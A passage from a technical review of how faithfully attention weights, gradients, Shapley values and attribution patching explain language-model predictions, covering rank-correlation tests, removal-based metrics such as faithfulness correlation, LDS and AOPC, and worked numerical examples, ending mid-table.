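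*Sparse attention might be explanation* (2020), a blog post by a student who had worked on replicating the study, described a test using a form of attention that sets some weights to exactly zero. The test compared only the top k words, where k was the number of words with non-zero weights. For one of two attention types, attention seemed to agree with gradients and leave-one-out as well as those two agreed with each other. The student later traced this result to a bug in the code for the top-k correlation.

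### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In a second set of experiments, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and left the hidden states alone. They reasoned that if the weights explained a prediction, changing them should change the prediction. But shuffling the weights at random often made little difference. For one negative film review, the median change in the output was 0.006. For each text, they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed a classification output by no more than 0.01, and they often found weights that were almost maximally different. Records of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in them are decisive.

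Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied to this second set. They called the correlation experiments "convincing" and did not contest them. Pinter had been more critical in an earlier blog post, as Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) recalled in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* The post objected that rank correlation is not always appropriate and that the study lacked baselines. In reply, Jain conceded that rank correlation ignores magnitudes and that a long tail of small scores can lower it artificially.

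Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention weights come from a trained part of the model, so weights that this part would never produce cannot count as equally good explanations. Searching for alternative weights separately for each text also allows too much freedom, because the model combines 179 hidden states into one number for an average IMDB review, and many different weightings give the same total. Finding a second explanation also does not make the first one false.

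They then tested whether the models needed attention. Forcing the weights to be equal lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. They concluded that neither news dataset was a useful test case. This may help explain the very low correlations on 20 Newsgroups, since training does little to make the weights informative when a model can do the task without them. It can't be the whole explanation, because attention made even less difference on AG News, where its τ with leave-one-out was 0.32 to 0.35.

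To measure how much attention varies with the random seed alone, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their seeds. The models' attention weights were similar on SST, but on diabetes records from the negative class they differed so much that Jain and Wallace's altered weights looked less remarkable. This baseline applies to the altered weights but not to the correlations, because two models can have different attention weights that each rank the words correctly for their own model. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not measure how τ varied across the eight models.

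They also trained complete models to reproduce the original predictions with different attention weights. These models had F1 scores on a par with the originals, but moving the weights a given distance from the original ones changed the predictions more than it had in the text-by-text search. They then used the resulting weights in a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. On IMDB, this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original BiLSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the retrained model's weights. On three of the four datasets, it performed much worse with the retrained model's weights than with the original ones.

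The result shows that trained attention carries information about which words indicate the answer. It doesn't establish that attention is faithful to the BiLSTM, because the information helped a different model, and Wiegreffe and Pinter described it as a measure of importance that does not depend on the model. Their later summary, *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), gives the example of a hidden state at the position of "movie" that draws 80% of its content from "movie" and 20% from "the" and "good". Attention can mislead here, because a high weight on that state does not mean that "movie" alone was important.

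### Whether attribution methods agree with one another

In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Bastings and Filippova questioned why anyone would use attention to find the important words when other attribution methods exist for that purpose. Meanwhile, several papers had begun to treat those methods as a standard, presenting higher correlation with them as evidence that a new form of attention was more faithful. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), Neely, Schouten and colleagues tested whether the methods agreed with one another well enough to serve as a standard.

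The study compared attention with Integrated Gradients, two versions of SHAP, LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions on many altered copies of a text, and DeepLIFT, which scores the difference between the actual input and a reference input. The models were a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a small transformer, each trained from three seeds on five datasets. The methods were used to explain 500 test texts per model. For DistilBERT, the attention scores came from attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers into one score per token.

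On DistilBERT, the average τ between attention rollout and the other methods was between 0.05 and 0.27. Apart from two pairs that share most of their calculation, the other methods correlated no better with one another, with τ between 0.003 and 0.29. Even the two versions of SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, had a τ of at most 0.18. On the BiLSTM, the five other methods correlated fairly well with one another on IMDB film reviews, with τ between 0.56 and 0.94, while attention's τ with them was only 0.20 to 0.25.

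Jain and Wallace objected that attention disagrees with other scores that agree with each other. This held for the BiLSTM on simple tasks but not for the transformer. Neely and colleagues urged researchers to stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention explanations. They noted that heatmaps can look alike even when τ is near zero. In one film-review example, almost all the methods highlighted "technically", but the average τ between them was 0.01. They also doubted that a prediction has one ideal ranking of words that every method should recover.

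They recommended instead trying several methods and asking people whether the explanations match human intuition, along with other diagnostic tests. This proposal is harder to accept because matching intuition shows that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful.

Jukić and colleagues proposed replacing τ with Pearson's r, which is less sensitive to changes in the order of small scores. On real transformers, the choice of coefficient made less difference than in their *Rashomon* example. They found τ values of 0.10 to 0.13 and r values of 0.20 to 0.27 between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on DistilBERT, which is still poor agreement. Neely and colleagues had also computed r and Spearman's ρ and got results similar to those for τ. Unimportant words lower the coefficient, but they don't account for most of the disagreement.

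A change in training had a larger effect. Jukić and colleagues suspected that attribution methods disagree for the same reason that attention fails, namely that hidden states mix information from many words. They therefore retrained the models with a penalty that encouraged each hidden state to stay close to the representation of its own word. On SST, this raised the average r between methods on DistilBERT from 0.28 to 0.60 and lowered F1 only from 0.83 to 0.82. This supports their suspicion, but the penalised network is a different model, so better agreement about its predictions doesn't show which explanation of the original model was right.

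Jukić and colleagues also found that the methods agreed least on texts the models learned easily. On a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, average r was 0.28 for these texts and 0.48 for ambiguous ones. They suggested that easy texts contain so much evidence for the correct answer that small changes hardly affect the prediction. This redundancy would also affect leave-one-out scores, because when no single deletion changes the prediction much, tiny differences determine how the words are ranked.

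### Agreement with a method and agreement with an intervention

The dispute conflated two uses of rank correlation. Jain and Wallace correlated attention with gradients, which compares two attribution methods, and with leave-one-out scores, which compares an attribution method with an intervention. Neely et al. and Jukić et al. only compared attribution methods with each other.

Comparing methods with each other tests faithfulness only if the reference method is faithful. Jukić and colleagues acknowledged that their approach assumes most methods are close to the truth, which they could not verify. High agreement may come from shared arithmetic. Integrated Gradients and the version of SHAP built on it had a τ of 0.94 on the BiLSTM for IMDB, but this provides little independent confirmation because the methods are so closely related. Two methods can also agree and both be wrong about the effect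 of removing a component.

Neely and colleagues' main objection, that no attribution method has earned the role of a standard, therefore applies to comparisons between attribution methods but not to leave-one-out, which measures the effect of a deletion directly. Their doubt about an ideal ranking is also much weaker there, because deleting single words and recording the change in probability defines one ranking for that purpose. Another kind of removal may define a different ranking, so Jukić and colleagues' assumption that a single trained model can have only one true ranking is too strong.

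The objection about unimportant words concerns the coefficient, so it applies to both uses. Mixing in the hidden states also affects both, but it is a reason to expect a low correlation, not a flaw in the test. If a BiLSTM's attention weights describe hidden states that no longer correspond to words, a low τ with leave-one-out is a good reason not to highlight words with them. The weights might still rank the hidden states well. Jain and Wiegreffe describe a 2019 study by Serrano and Smith that tested this directly by setting attention weights to zero in order of size and recording when the model's decision changed. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) summarises the result as showing that large weights did not necessarily mean high importance in that test either.

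Liu and colleagues added an objection that concerns only interventions. A heavily weighted word may count against the prediction, and a correlation of absolute scores hides this. Their test removes the component with the largest score and checks whether the model's confidence moves in the direction the score implies. Across nine explanation methods and nine datasets, raw attention was among the worst performers because it can't express a negative effect. Multiplying attention by its gradient, which supplies a sign, greatly reduced the errors.

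Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections to the altered weights don't apply to either use. Changing the weights while keeping every word tests whether the prediction depends on those particular weights, not whether the weights rank the words by their effects.

### Attention as a predictor of removal effects in 2025 and 2026

Jain and Wiegreffe calculated in 2023 that a large language model with 13 billion parameters produces about 160,000 attention patterns for an input of 100 tokens. They concluded that attention was no longer very useful for explaining single predictions, though it remained important for studying how transformers work in general.

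Newer work uses the attention weights of many heads to predict the effects of interventions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduced AT2, which learns to combine the weights of different heads to predict the effect of removing a source text. AT2 attributes outputs about as well as earlier methods that need far more computation. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) trained a small network on 200 maths problems to predict the likelihood that remains after deleting each token in a chain of reasoning. The network's inputs were the average attention that the token receives from later tokens in each head of Llama 3.1 8B. On 1,000 new problems, its predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with the measured values. For normally distributed scores, that corresponds to a τ of about 0.68, well above anything Jain and Wallace found for a BiLSTM.

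The two results are compatible. The 2019 test treated a single attention weight as a word's importance, whereas the 2026 network learned from measured deletions which heads to use and how. Its success shows that attention patterns contain information about the effects of deletion, but does not support treating any single weight as an importance score. These predictors are also limited by their training examples. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses 1,152 attention features to estimate how much each region of an image matters to a model's reasoning. Its predictor learned only from cases with correct final answers, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to explain mistakes.

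Raw attention still does poorly. *Contribution Weights* (2026) proposed another score, based on the geometry of attention, and compared it with raw attention by removing the tokens that each ranked highest or lowest. The new score identified both critical and dispensable tokens more reliably. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a particular word. In the cases where the model was most likely to use the forbidden word, attention to it averaged 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when it didn't. These averages cover all heads, so they could hide a difference in a few heads.

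Noise in the measured effects limits how high any correlation with them can be. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) replaces words such as articles and prepositions and measures the drop in the probability of a later word. The average effect varied by up to a factor of two across repeated runs with identical settings, apparently because the text samples were small.

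Researchers now also use rank correlation to check other attribution methods directly against interventions. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to edit a language model's activations at every token, so that the model would respond as if someone had added a suggestion to the prompt or taken it out. They scored the edits with Integrated Gradients. In each text, they then removed the five edits with the largest scores and five random ones, one at a time. The median ρ between an edit's score and the effect of removing it was 0.58 for a Gemma model and 0.68 for a DeepSeek model. Including the top five probably raised these values, because it widened the range of scores. Ranking the edits by size alone, the kind of baseline that Pinter had found missing in 2019, gave a median ρ of 0.36 and 0.53.

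## Removing words and pixels: when the kind of removal changes the result

Jain and Wallace measured each word's effect by deleting only that word. Deleting several words together, or replacing words with others, could have changed the correlation with attention, even for the same model and text.

### Faithfulness correlation

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, defined a test that removes several components at once. The researcher fixes a subset size, draws random subsets S of that size from the components of an input x, and replaces the components in each subset with baseline values. Faithfulness correlation is Pearson's r, across subsets, between the summed attribution scores of the replaced components and the drop in the output:

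corr_S ( Σ_{i∈S} aᵢ , f(x) − f(x with S replaced) )

If each subset contains one component, this is the ordinary comparison with single removals. Larger subsets can give a different result because components interact.

Suppose a text has four words, A to D. The model's output is 4 if at least one of A and B is present, plus 2 if C is present, plus 1 if D is present, so the full text scores 7. Removing only A or only B changes nothing, because the other is still there. The leave-one-out scores are therefore 0, 0, 2 and 1. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 2 and 1, since A and B split the 4 points equally. The comparison below tests both lists on subsets of two words.

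| Removed pair | Drop in output | Sum of leave-one-out scores | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A, D | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B, C | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B, D | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C, D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Which scores look more faithful depends on the subset size. Across single words, r is 1 for the leave-one-out scores, by definition, and −0.17 for the Shapley values. Across the six pairs, r is −0.08 for the leave-one-out scores and 0.47 for the Shapley values.

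An r of 0.47 is also the highest that any four scores could reach on these pairs. The effect of removing A depends on whether B remains, and a sum of separate scores can't represent that. A low faithfulness correlation may therefore come from interactions inside the model rather than from a fault in the attribution method.

The choice of baseline can change the ranking even when the inputs don't interact. Suppose a model adds two numbers and the input is (5, 4). If the baseline is zero, replacing each number in turn lowers the output by 5 and 4. If the baseline is the average input, say (4, 1), the drops are 1 and 3, which reverses the ranking. Bhatt and colleagues mention several ways to choose a baseline, including an input on which the model's output is near zero, the average of the training data, and values from a generative model. Each is reasonable, so no single list of intervention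 scores is the correct reference for a model.

Sampling also adds some error. A 100-word text has about 10²⁹ subsets of 50 words, so researchers can test only a tiny fraction of them, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that the resulting estimate may be inaccurate.

### The linear datamodeling score

A closely related measure comes from research on training data, where the components are training examples and removing them means training the model again without them. *TRAK* (2023) introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for this purpose. It is the Spearman correlation, over many random subsets S of the training data, between the predicted and measured outputs:

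LDS = ρ( Σ_{i∈S} aᵢ , f(S) )

Here S contains the examples the researcher keeps, and f(S) is the output of a model trained on them. Using the removed examples and the drop in output would give the same ρ, because both rankings would reverse. LDS differs from faithfulness correlation mainly in using ranks. In the four-word example, where a pair is half the text, LDS would be 0.09 for the leave-one-out scores and 0.50 for the Shapley values.

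*ContextCite* (2024) applied LDS to the text a language model receives, deleting random sets of passages and measuring the probability the model still assigned to its original response. It also reported the drop in log-probability after deleting only the k passages with the highest scores. A method can do well on this top-k test by finding a few important passages, whereas LDS also depends on the scores of the other passages.

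The "linear" in linear datamodeling score (LDS) refers to the sum of separate scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) measured how much information this sum loses. It tested predictors that estimate the result of training on a whole subset and can therefore account for interactions. One nonlinear predictor's direct predictions correlated with the measured results at ρ = 0.738. When the same predictor was reduced to one score per group of training examples, the LDS was only 0.386. Since the predictor was the same, most of that shortfall comes from reducing interactions to separate scores.

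Subset size may matter less in practice than in the four-word example. On a two-class image task, *TRAK* compared each test image's LDS using models trained on half of the training data with its LDS using models trained on three-quarters. The two sets of values were highly correlated.

Noise in the measured outputs also lowers LDS. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that if λ is the ratio of training noise to real variation between subsets, and researchers average R training runs per subset, the Pearson version of the score shrinks from r to

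r / √(1 + λ/R)

For an image classifier they estimated λ at 3.43. A perfect attribution method would then get about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with the usual five. Deleting words from a prompt requires no retraining, so it avoids this source of noise. But it doesn't avoid a second one that Vary and colleagues describe, which is that ρ computed from few subsets is too close to zero on average. With M subsets and no ties, an unbiased estimate is

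((M + 1)ρ − 3τ) / (M − 2)

For example, if ten subsets give a ρ of 0.50 and a τ of 0.36, the corrected ρ is 0.55. In the image experiment, 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as 96 without it.

### ICE: two kinds of removal in seven language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested how much the kind of removal matters for seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They scored tokens with gradients and with attention weights averaged over all layers and heads. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, removed the rest, and computed how much of the prediction survived:

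retention = (s(kept) − s(empty)) / (s(full) − s(empty))

where s is the model's score for its prediction. In their example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78. The score is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 with an empty input, so retention is 0.22/0.28 = 0.79.

They then repeated the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that retained less than the highlighted tokens did, so random highlighting would score about 50%. Removing most of a text may hurt a prediction whatever words remain, but the random sets go through the same removal, so damage that affects all sets equally cannot change the win rate.

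Basu and Chakraborty compared two removal operators. Deletion takes the tokens out and closes the gaps. Retrieval infill replaces the tokens with passages from other texts in the dataset, filtered to remove words that would indicate an answer. The table gives attention's percentage win rates under deletion and then under infill.

| Model | SST-2 (film-review sentences) | IMDB (full film reviews) | e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | AG News (news topics) |
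|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
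| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

The largest gap between deletion and infill is 44 percentage points, for attention in Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI. Attention scores very well under deletion but worse than random under infill. The win rate for gradients hardly changes, at 83.7% and 83.4%. A researcher who used deletion would therefore rank attention slightly above gradients, while one who used infill would rank it far below them.

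Gaps of this size were rare. In the 21 combinations of a model with one of the three short-text datasets, deletion gave the higher win rate 14 times, with a median difference of 1.7 points. The mean difference was 4.6 points, or 2.7 without the Llama 3.2 result.

**Text length.** On IMDB, the only dataset of long texts, the direction reversed for four of the seven models. Llama 3.1, for example, rose from 52.5% under deletion to 75.3% under infill. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly degraded input, while infill preserves its natural length. On a short text, deletion leaves a few highlighted words with no others to influence the prediction, but infill surrounds them with words from other texts, which may carry their own sentiment. This explanation is plausible, but the effect of length can't be separated from IMDB's other features using one dataset,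 and three models did not follow the pattern.

Under deletion, 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, dataset and attribution method did worse than random, with win rates below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty call these anti-faithful. Fourteen of them used gradients. In four film-review sentences that they examined closely, gradients highlighted function words such as "a" rather than adjectives such as "gorgeous", and the win rate was 0% with both operators.

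Many of the 18 win rates below chance, which make up a third of all combinations, are only just below it, such as 49.4% and 49.6%. The confidence intervals in the paper extend up to 5.5 points on either side, and only nine of the 18 rates are more than 5.5 points below 50%. Only two are below 40%, the threshold that the paper's colour chart uses for anti-faithful results. The lowest rate for attention under deletion in any language was 15.8%, for GPT-2 on French reviews, but a separate experiment in the appendix gave 49.0% for the same model, language and share of tokens. The wording of the prompt also made a large difference, with the win rate for attention in GPT-2 ranging from 43.4% to 72.7% across five prompts for SST-2.

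The e-SNLI dataset includes the words that human annotators considered important. For three of the models, Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the highlighted words overlapped with the annotators' words, then correlated this overlap with the win rate across texts. All six correlations were between −0.02 and 0.04. With 351 to 493 texts in each comparison, a true correlation above about 0.14 is unlikely. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, at least for one task.

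Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for both operators and treating agreement between them as stronger evidence. The two agree for Qwen 2.5 on e-SNLI, for example, with win rates of 77.3% and 77.5%. The advice is sensible, but both operators test only whether the highlighted words are enough to support the prediction, not whether the model would make the same prediction without them.

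### Inputs unlike the training data

Sundararajan and colleagues warned that a removal can change the output simply because the altered input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training. This effect is hard to separate from a component's true importance, which nobody knows for an ordinary model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, avoided this difficulty by setting a network's weights by hand.

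Their network takes an image with four coloured patches on a dark background and identifies the patch colour with the most pixels by counting them. Each pixel of the winning colour counts towards the answer, each pixel of another patch colour counts against it, and background pixels have no effect. The true attributions for these three kinds of pixel are therefore 1, −1 and 0, respectively.

To imitate a trained network's response to unfamiliar inputs, Zhang and colleagues added channels that stay inactive for the expected colours and disturb the count when any other colour appears. The background had the RGB value (20, 20, 20), and the removal tests followed common practice by replacing pixels with pure black, (0, 0, 0). People can hardly see the difference, but every black pixel disturbed the network.

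Zhang and colleagues then compared three removal metrics. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image, and Deletion removes them from the full image, both in order of the pixels' attribution scores. Sensitivity-N is similar to faithfulness correlation. It repeatedly removes N random pixels, correlates the change in output with the summed attributions, and does this for different values of N. They ranked eight attribution methods by each metric and computed ρ between that ranking and the ranking by accuracy against the true attribution.

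| Metric | ρ with the truth when unfamiliar colours disturb the network | ρ with the truth when they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

All three metrics were less accurate when the removal produced unfamiliar inputs, but the exact values are doubtful. Recomputing ρ from the rankings printed in the appendix gives −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 with unfamiliar inputs, and 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43 without them, which is a larger drop than reported. The two columns also use different ground truths: one counts only pixels that support the answer, and the other includes pixels that count against it. With only eight methods, unrelated rankings would often give a ρ anywhere within about ±0.7.

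A simpler network gave clearer evidence that removal metrics can work. It counts white pixels on a black background, so replacing a pixel with black really removes it. The three metrics' rankings of eleven attribution methods correlated with the true ranking at ρ = 0.94, 0.98 and 1.00. The task was also easier because no pixel lowers the count and because Zhang and colleagues adapted the metrics to check one pixel at a time.

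A trained network may tolerate a slightly wrong shade of black better than a network designed to react to it. But Basu and Chakraborty found a similar problem in GPT-2, which has no standard token for a missing word. On 100 SST-2 sentences, the win rate for attention was 59.8% when they deleted words and about 13% when they replaced them with markers for unknown or empty text. Using the same markers in the random sets did not cancel the effect of the unfamiliar input.

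Retrieval infill is one attempt at a remedy. Basu and Chakraborty describe another, which is to fine-tune the model on altered inputs before the test so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. But the test then measures the fine-tuned model, which may use its inputs differently from the original.

### Comparing scores across models

Removal scores also depend on how a model spreads its reliance over its inputs. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, studied the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). The researcher removes components one after another, starting with the highest attribution, and averages the drop in output over all N steps:

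AOPC = (1/N) Σᵢ [ f(x) − f(x without its top i components) ]

They give two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1. The first has weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Each weight is also the true contribution of its input. With perfect attributions, removing the inputs one by one, largest attribution first, produces total drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 in the first model's output, which average 0.75. The average for the second model is 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because its model relies mostly on one input.

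Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any order of removal could produce for that model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both linear models now get 1. They can try every order only for short texts, so for longer ones they use a search that keeps the most promising partial orders at each step. The range varied widely between real models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second.

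They tested language models of four architectures on five datasets and measured Kendall's τ between the rankings before and after normalisation. When they ranked models, τ was between 0.25 and 0.93 for removals that start with the highest-scoring words, and between 0.43 and 1 for removals that start with the lowest. When they ranked attribution methods within one model, τ was between 0.81 and 0.99. For one model and one input, normalisation applies the same increasing formula to every method's scores, so it can't change the order of the methods, and the small changes arise only from averaging over inputs.

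The usual AOPC is therefore adequate for choosing an attribution method for one model, but not for deciding which of several models has the more faithful explanations. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had used it to compare models. They suspect that correlation measures have a similar weakness when components interact. The four-word example supports this suspicion, since the best possible attribution list had a faithfulness correlation of only 0.47, while a purely additive model would allow 1.

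### Why the criteria conflict

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) analysed why eight published criteria disagree. Some, including faithfulness correlation, require attributions to track changes in the output. Others, including AOPC, require the output to fall when the important components are removed. A third group requires the output to stay roughly the same when only the important components remain, or when the unimportant ones change.

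They built a four-input model to show that these requirements can conflict. Its full output is 20, and removing each input alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Removing the last two together lowers it by 19. The table compares three attribution lists by their average squared error against the single-removal drops and by how keeping or removing each list's top two inputs affects the output. The last column adds Spearman's ρ with the single-removal drops.

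| Attribution list | Squared error (lower is better) | Drop when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Drop when the top two are removed (higher is better) | ρ with single removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 | 1 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 | 0.4 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 | −0.6 |

A different list ranks first on each of the three criteria. The list that exactly predicts the effect of removing each input on its own comes last on the other two, and the list with a ρ of −0.6 does best when its top two inputs are removed.

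Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are not errors in measuring one underlying quantity. A reader could interpret an attribution list as predicting the effect of changing each input, ranking the inputs, or identifying a few inputs that are enough to produce the model's prediction, and the list does not specify which. It can be accurate under one interpretation and inaccurate under another, so the criterion should depend on what people will use the explanation for.

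Their main example is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a Shapley value. Their method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in risk score among factors such as credit history. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be an applicant who only just qualified, because the notice should explain why this application fell short of approval. One method in the official guidance makes a similar comparison. The Wells Fargo researchers allowed for a reference who only just qualified, but their illustration used a profile well inside the approved range.

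The purpose of the notice is less helpful for deciding how to score factors that interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method gives 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. Removing one factor at a time would work better for this applicant, because each interacting factor would score 4 and the notice would name those two. The same method would work badly for an applicant whose score includes a penalty that either of two factors can trigger alone. Removing one factor would leave the penalty in place, so both would appear harmless, like words A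 and B in the earlier example.

This makes it hard to defend any one kind of removal as the default for every purpose. Deletion is the right reference for someone who wants to know what would happen if they cut a passage from a prompt, because the model would receive the shortened prompt, even if it is unusual. A lender needs a comparison with a realistic applicant, which setting someone's income to zero would not provide. The choice between zero and mean ablation inside a network also depends on the purpose. Benchmarks of attribution methods are often not designed for a particular use, which makes a single kind of removal especially hard to justify. Researchers can still report at least two kinds, each with a matched random baseline, and give the ranking of methods under each.

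## Gradient estimates of activation patching in language and robot models

Attribution patching approximates each component's activation patching effect in the same unit, so any disagreement between the two should be approximation error. This error has a known mathematical form, and several papers from 2026 measure it and try to correct it. Direct contribution, which *reward-lens* also compares with patching, is not an approximation of the patching effect. Similarly, attention weights and Shapley values don't estimate the effect of removing one word, so they can disagree with it without being wrong.

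### The estimate and its error

Suppose a component's activation is a on one input and a + δ on another, where a and δ are lists of numbers. Let M(a) be the readout as a function of this activation, with everything else about the input fixed. Activation patching measures

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Neel Nanda's 2023 post *Attribution Patching: Activation Patching at Industrial Scale* proposed treating M as a straight line over the length of the patch. The estimate is then the gradient times the patch:

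Δ̂ = ∇M · δ

Two forward passes give δ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient.

By Taylor's theorem, the error of this estimate is

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M at a, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves, and Φ is a remainder. Doubling the patch multiplies the Hessian term by four and, for a smooth function, the bound on Φ by eight.

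For example, the function M(a) = 1 − e^(−a) rises steeply at first and then levels off. The table shows two patches that start from a = 0.

| Patch δ | True effect | Estimate | Estimate plus Hessian term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 4.00 | −4.00 |

The Hessian term removes most of the error for the small patch, but for the large patch it increases the error and reverses the sign. The result also depends on where the patch starts. A patch from a = 4 back to 0 has a true effect of −0.98 but an estimate of only −0.07, because the curve is nearly flat at 4. Some researchers take the gradient on the original input and others on the corrupted one, so the same curve can lead to an overestimate in one study and an underestimate in another.

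Errors change the ranking only if they differ between components. In the example, a second component with a linear effect of 0.45 would rank below the small patch by attribution (0.45 against 0.50) but above it by true effect (0.45 against 0.39).

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified a common cause of severe underestimates in attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions whose scores differ by 7, so the first gets a weight of 0.999. A patch that changes the difference to −7 lowers that weight by 0.998. The gradient estimate is a drop of only 0.013, because softmax is almost flat when one weight is close to 1. Their plot of true against estimated ranks shows many important queries and keys far down the estimated ranking. To correct this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model.

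### Circuit discovery with weakly correlated estimates

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used attribution patching to estimate the effect of corrupting each edge (a connection between two components). They kept the k edges with the largest absolute estimates as the circuit, then compared it with circuits that earlier researchers had worked out for three tasks. The method recovered these circuits best on two tasks. On the third, it did worse than one version of ACDC, a slower search that uses activation patching.

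Attribution patching approximates the measurement that ACDC makes, so they checked whether it did well because the approximation was accurate. The approximation was inaccurate for a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, where estimated and measured edge effects had an R² of 0.27 (r = 0.52). For the edges with the largest errors, they gradually moved the activation from its original to its corrupted value and found that the curves flattened out, as in the example above, so the estimates were too large.

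Syed and colleagues also fitted a line with a slope of 0.531 and inferred that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. That doesn't follow, because the slope of an ordinary regression line is r times the ratio of the two standard deviations. With an r of 0.52, a slope of 0.53 means that the estimates and measurements had almost the same spread. The estimates were therefore not twice as large overall, although individual ones were often wrong.

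A method can recover a circuit despite a weak correlation, because it only has to rank the circuit's edges above the others. On one task, only six edges outside the circuit had an estimate beyond ±0.25. Syed and colleagues acknowledged that manually identified circuits are imperfect, so agreement with them is a noisy standard. On the Python task, running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching had kept worked better than attribution patching alone.

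They also found that the estimate fails completely when the readout is KL divergence, which researchers often use to measure how far the model's output distribution has moved from the original. Before any patch, this divergence is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is zero for every component and all the estimates are tied at zero.

### Rank agreement in five model families

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested the estimates in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They used three tasks:

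- **Names.** The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The corrupted prompt swaps the names.
- **Years.** The model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.
- **Facts.** The model completes a factual statement.

For years and facts, the corrupted prompt has one token near the start replaced with a random one. The table gives Kendall's τ between estimated and measured effects across attention heads, before and after a correction described below. Zhang and Wang averaged absolute scores over prompts before ranking them. The last column gives the overlap between the top ten heads in the estimated and measured rankings, before correction.

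| Model and task | Heads | τ | τ after correction | Top-10 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 144 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 93% |
| GPT-2, years | 144 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 384 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 70% |
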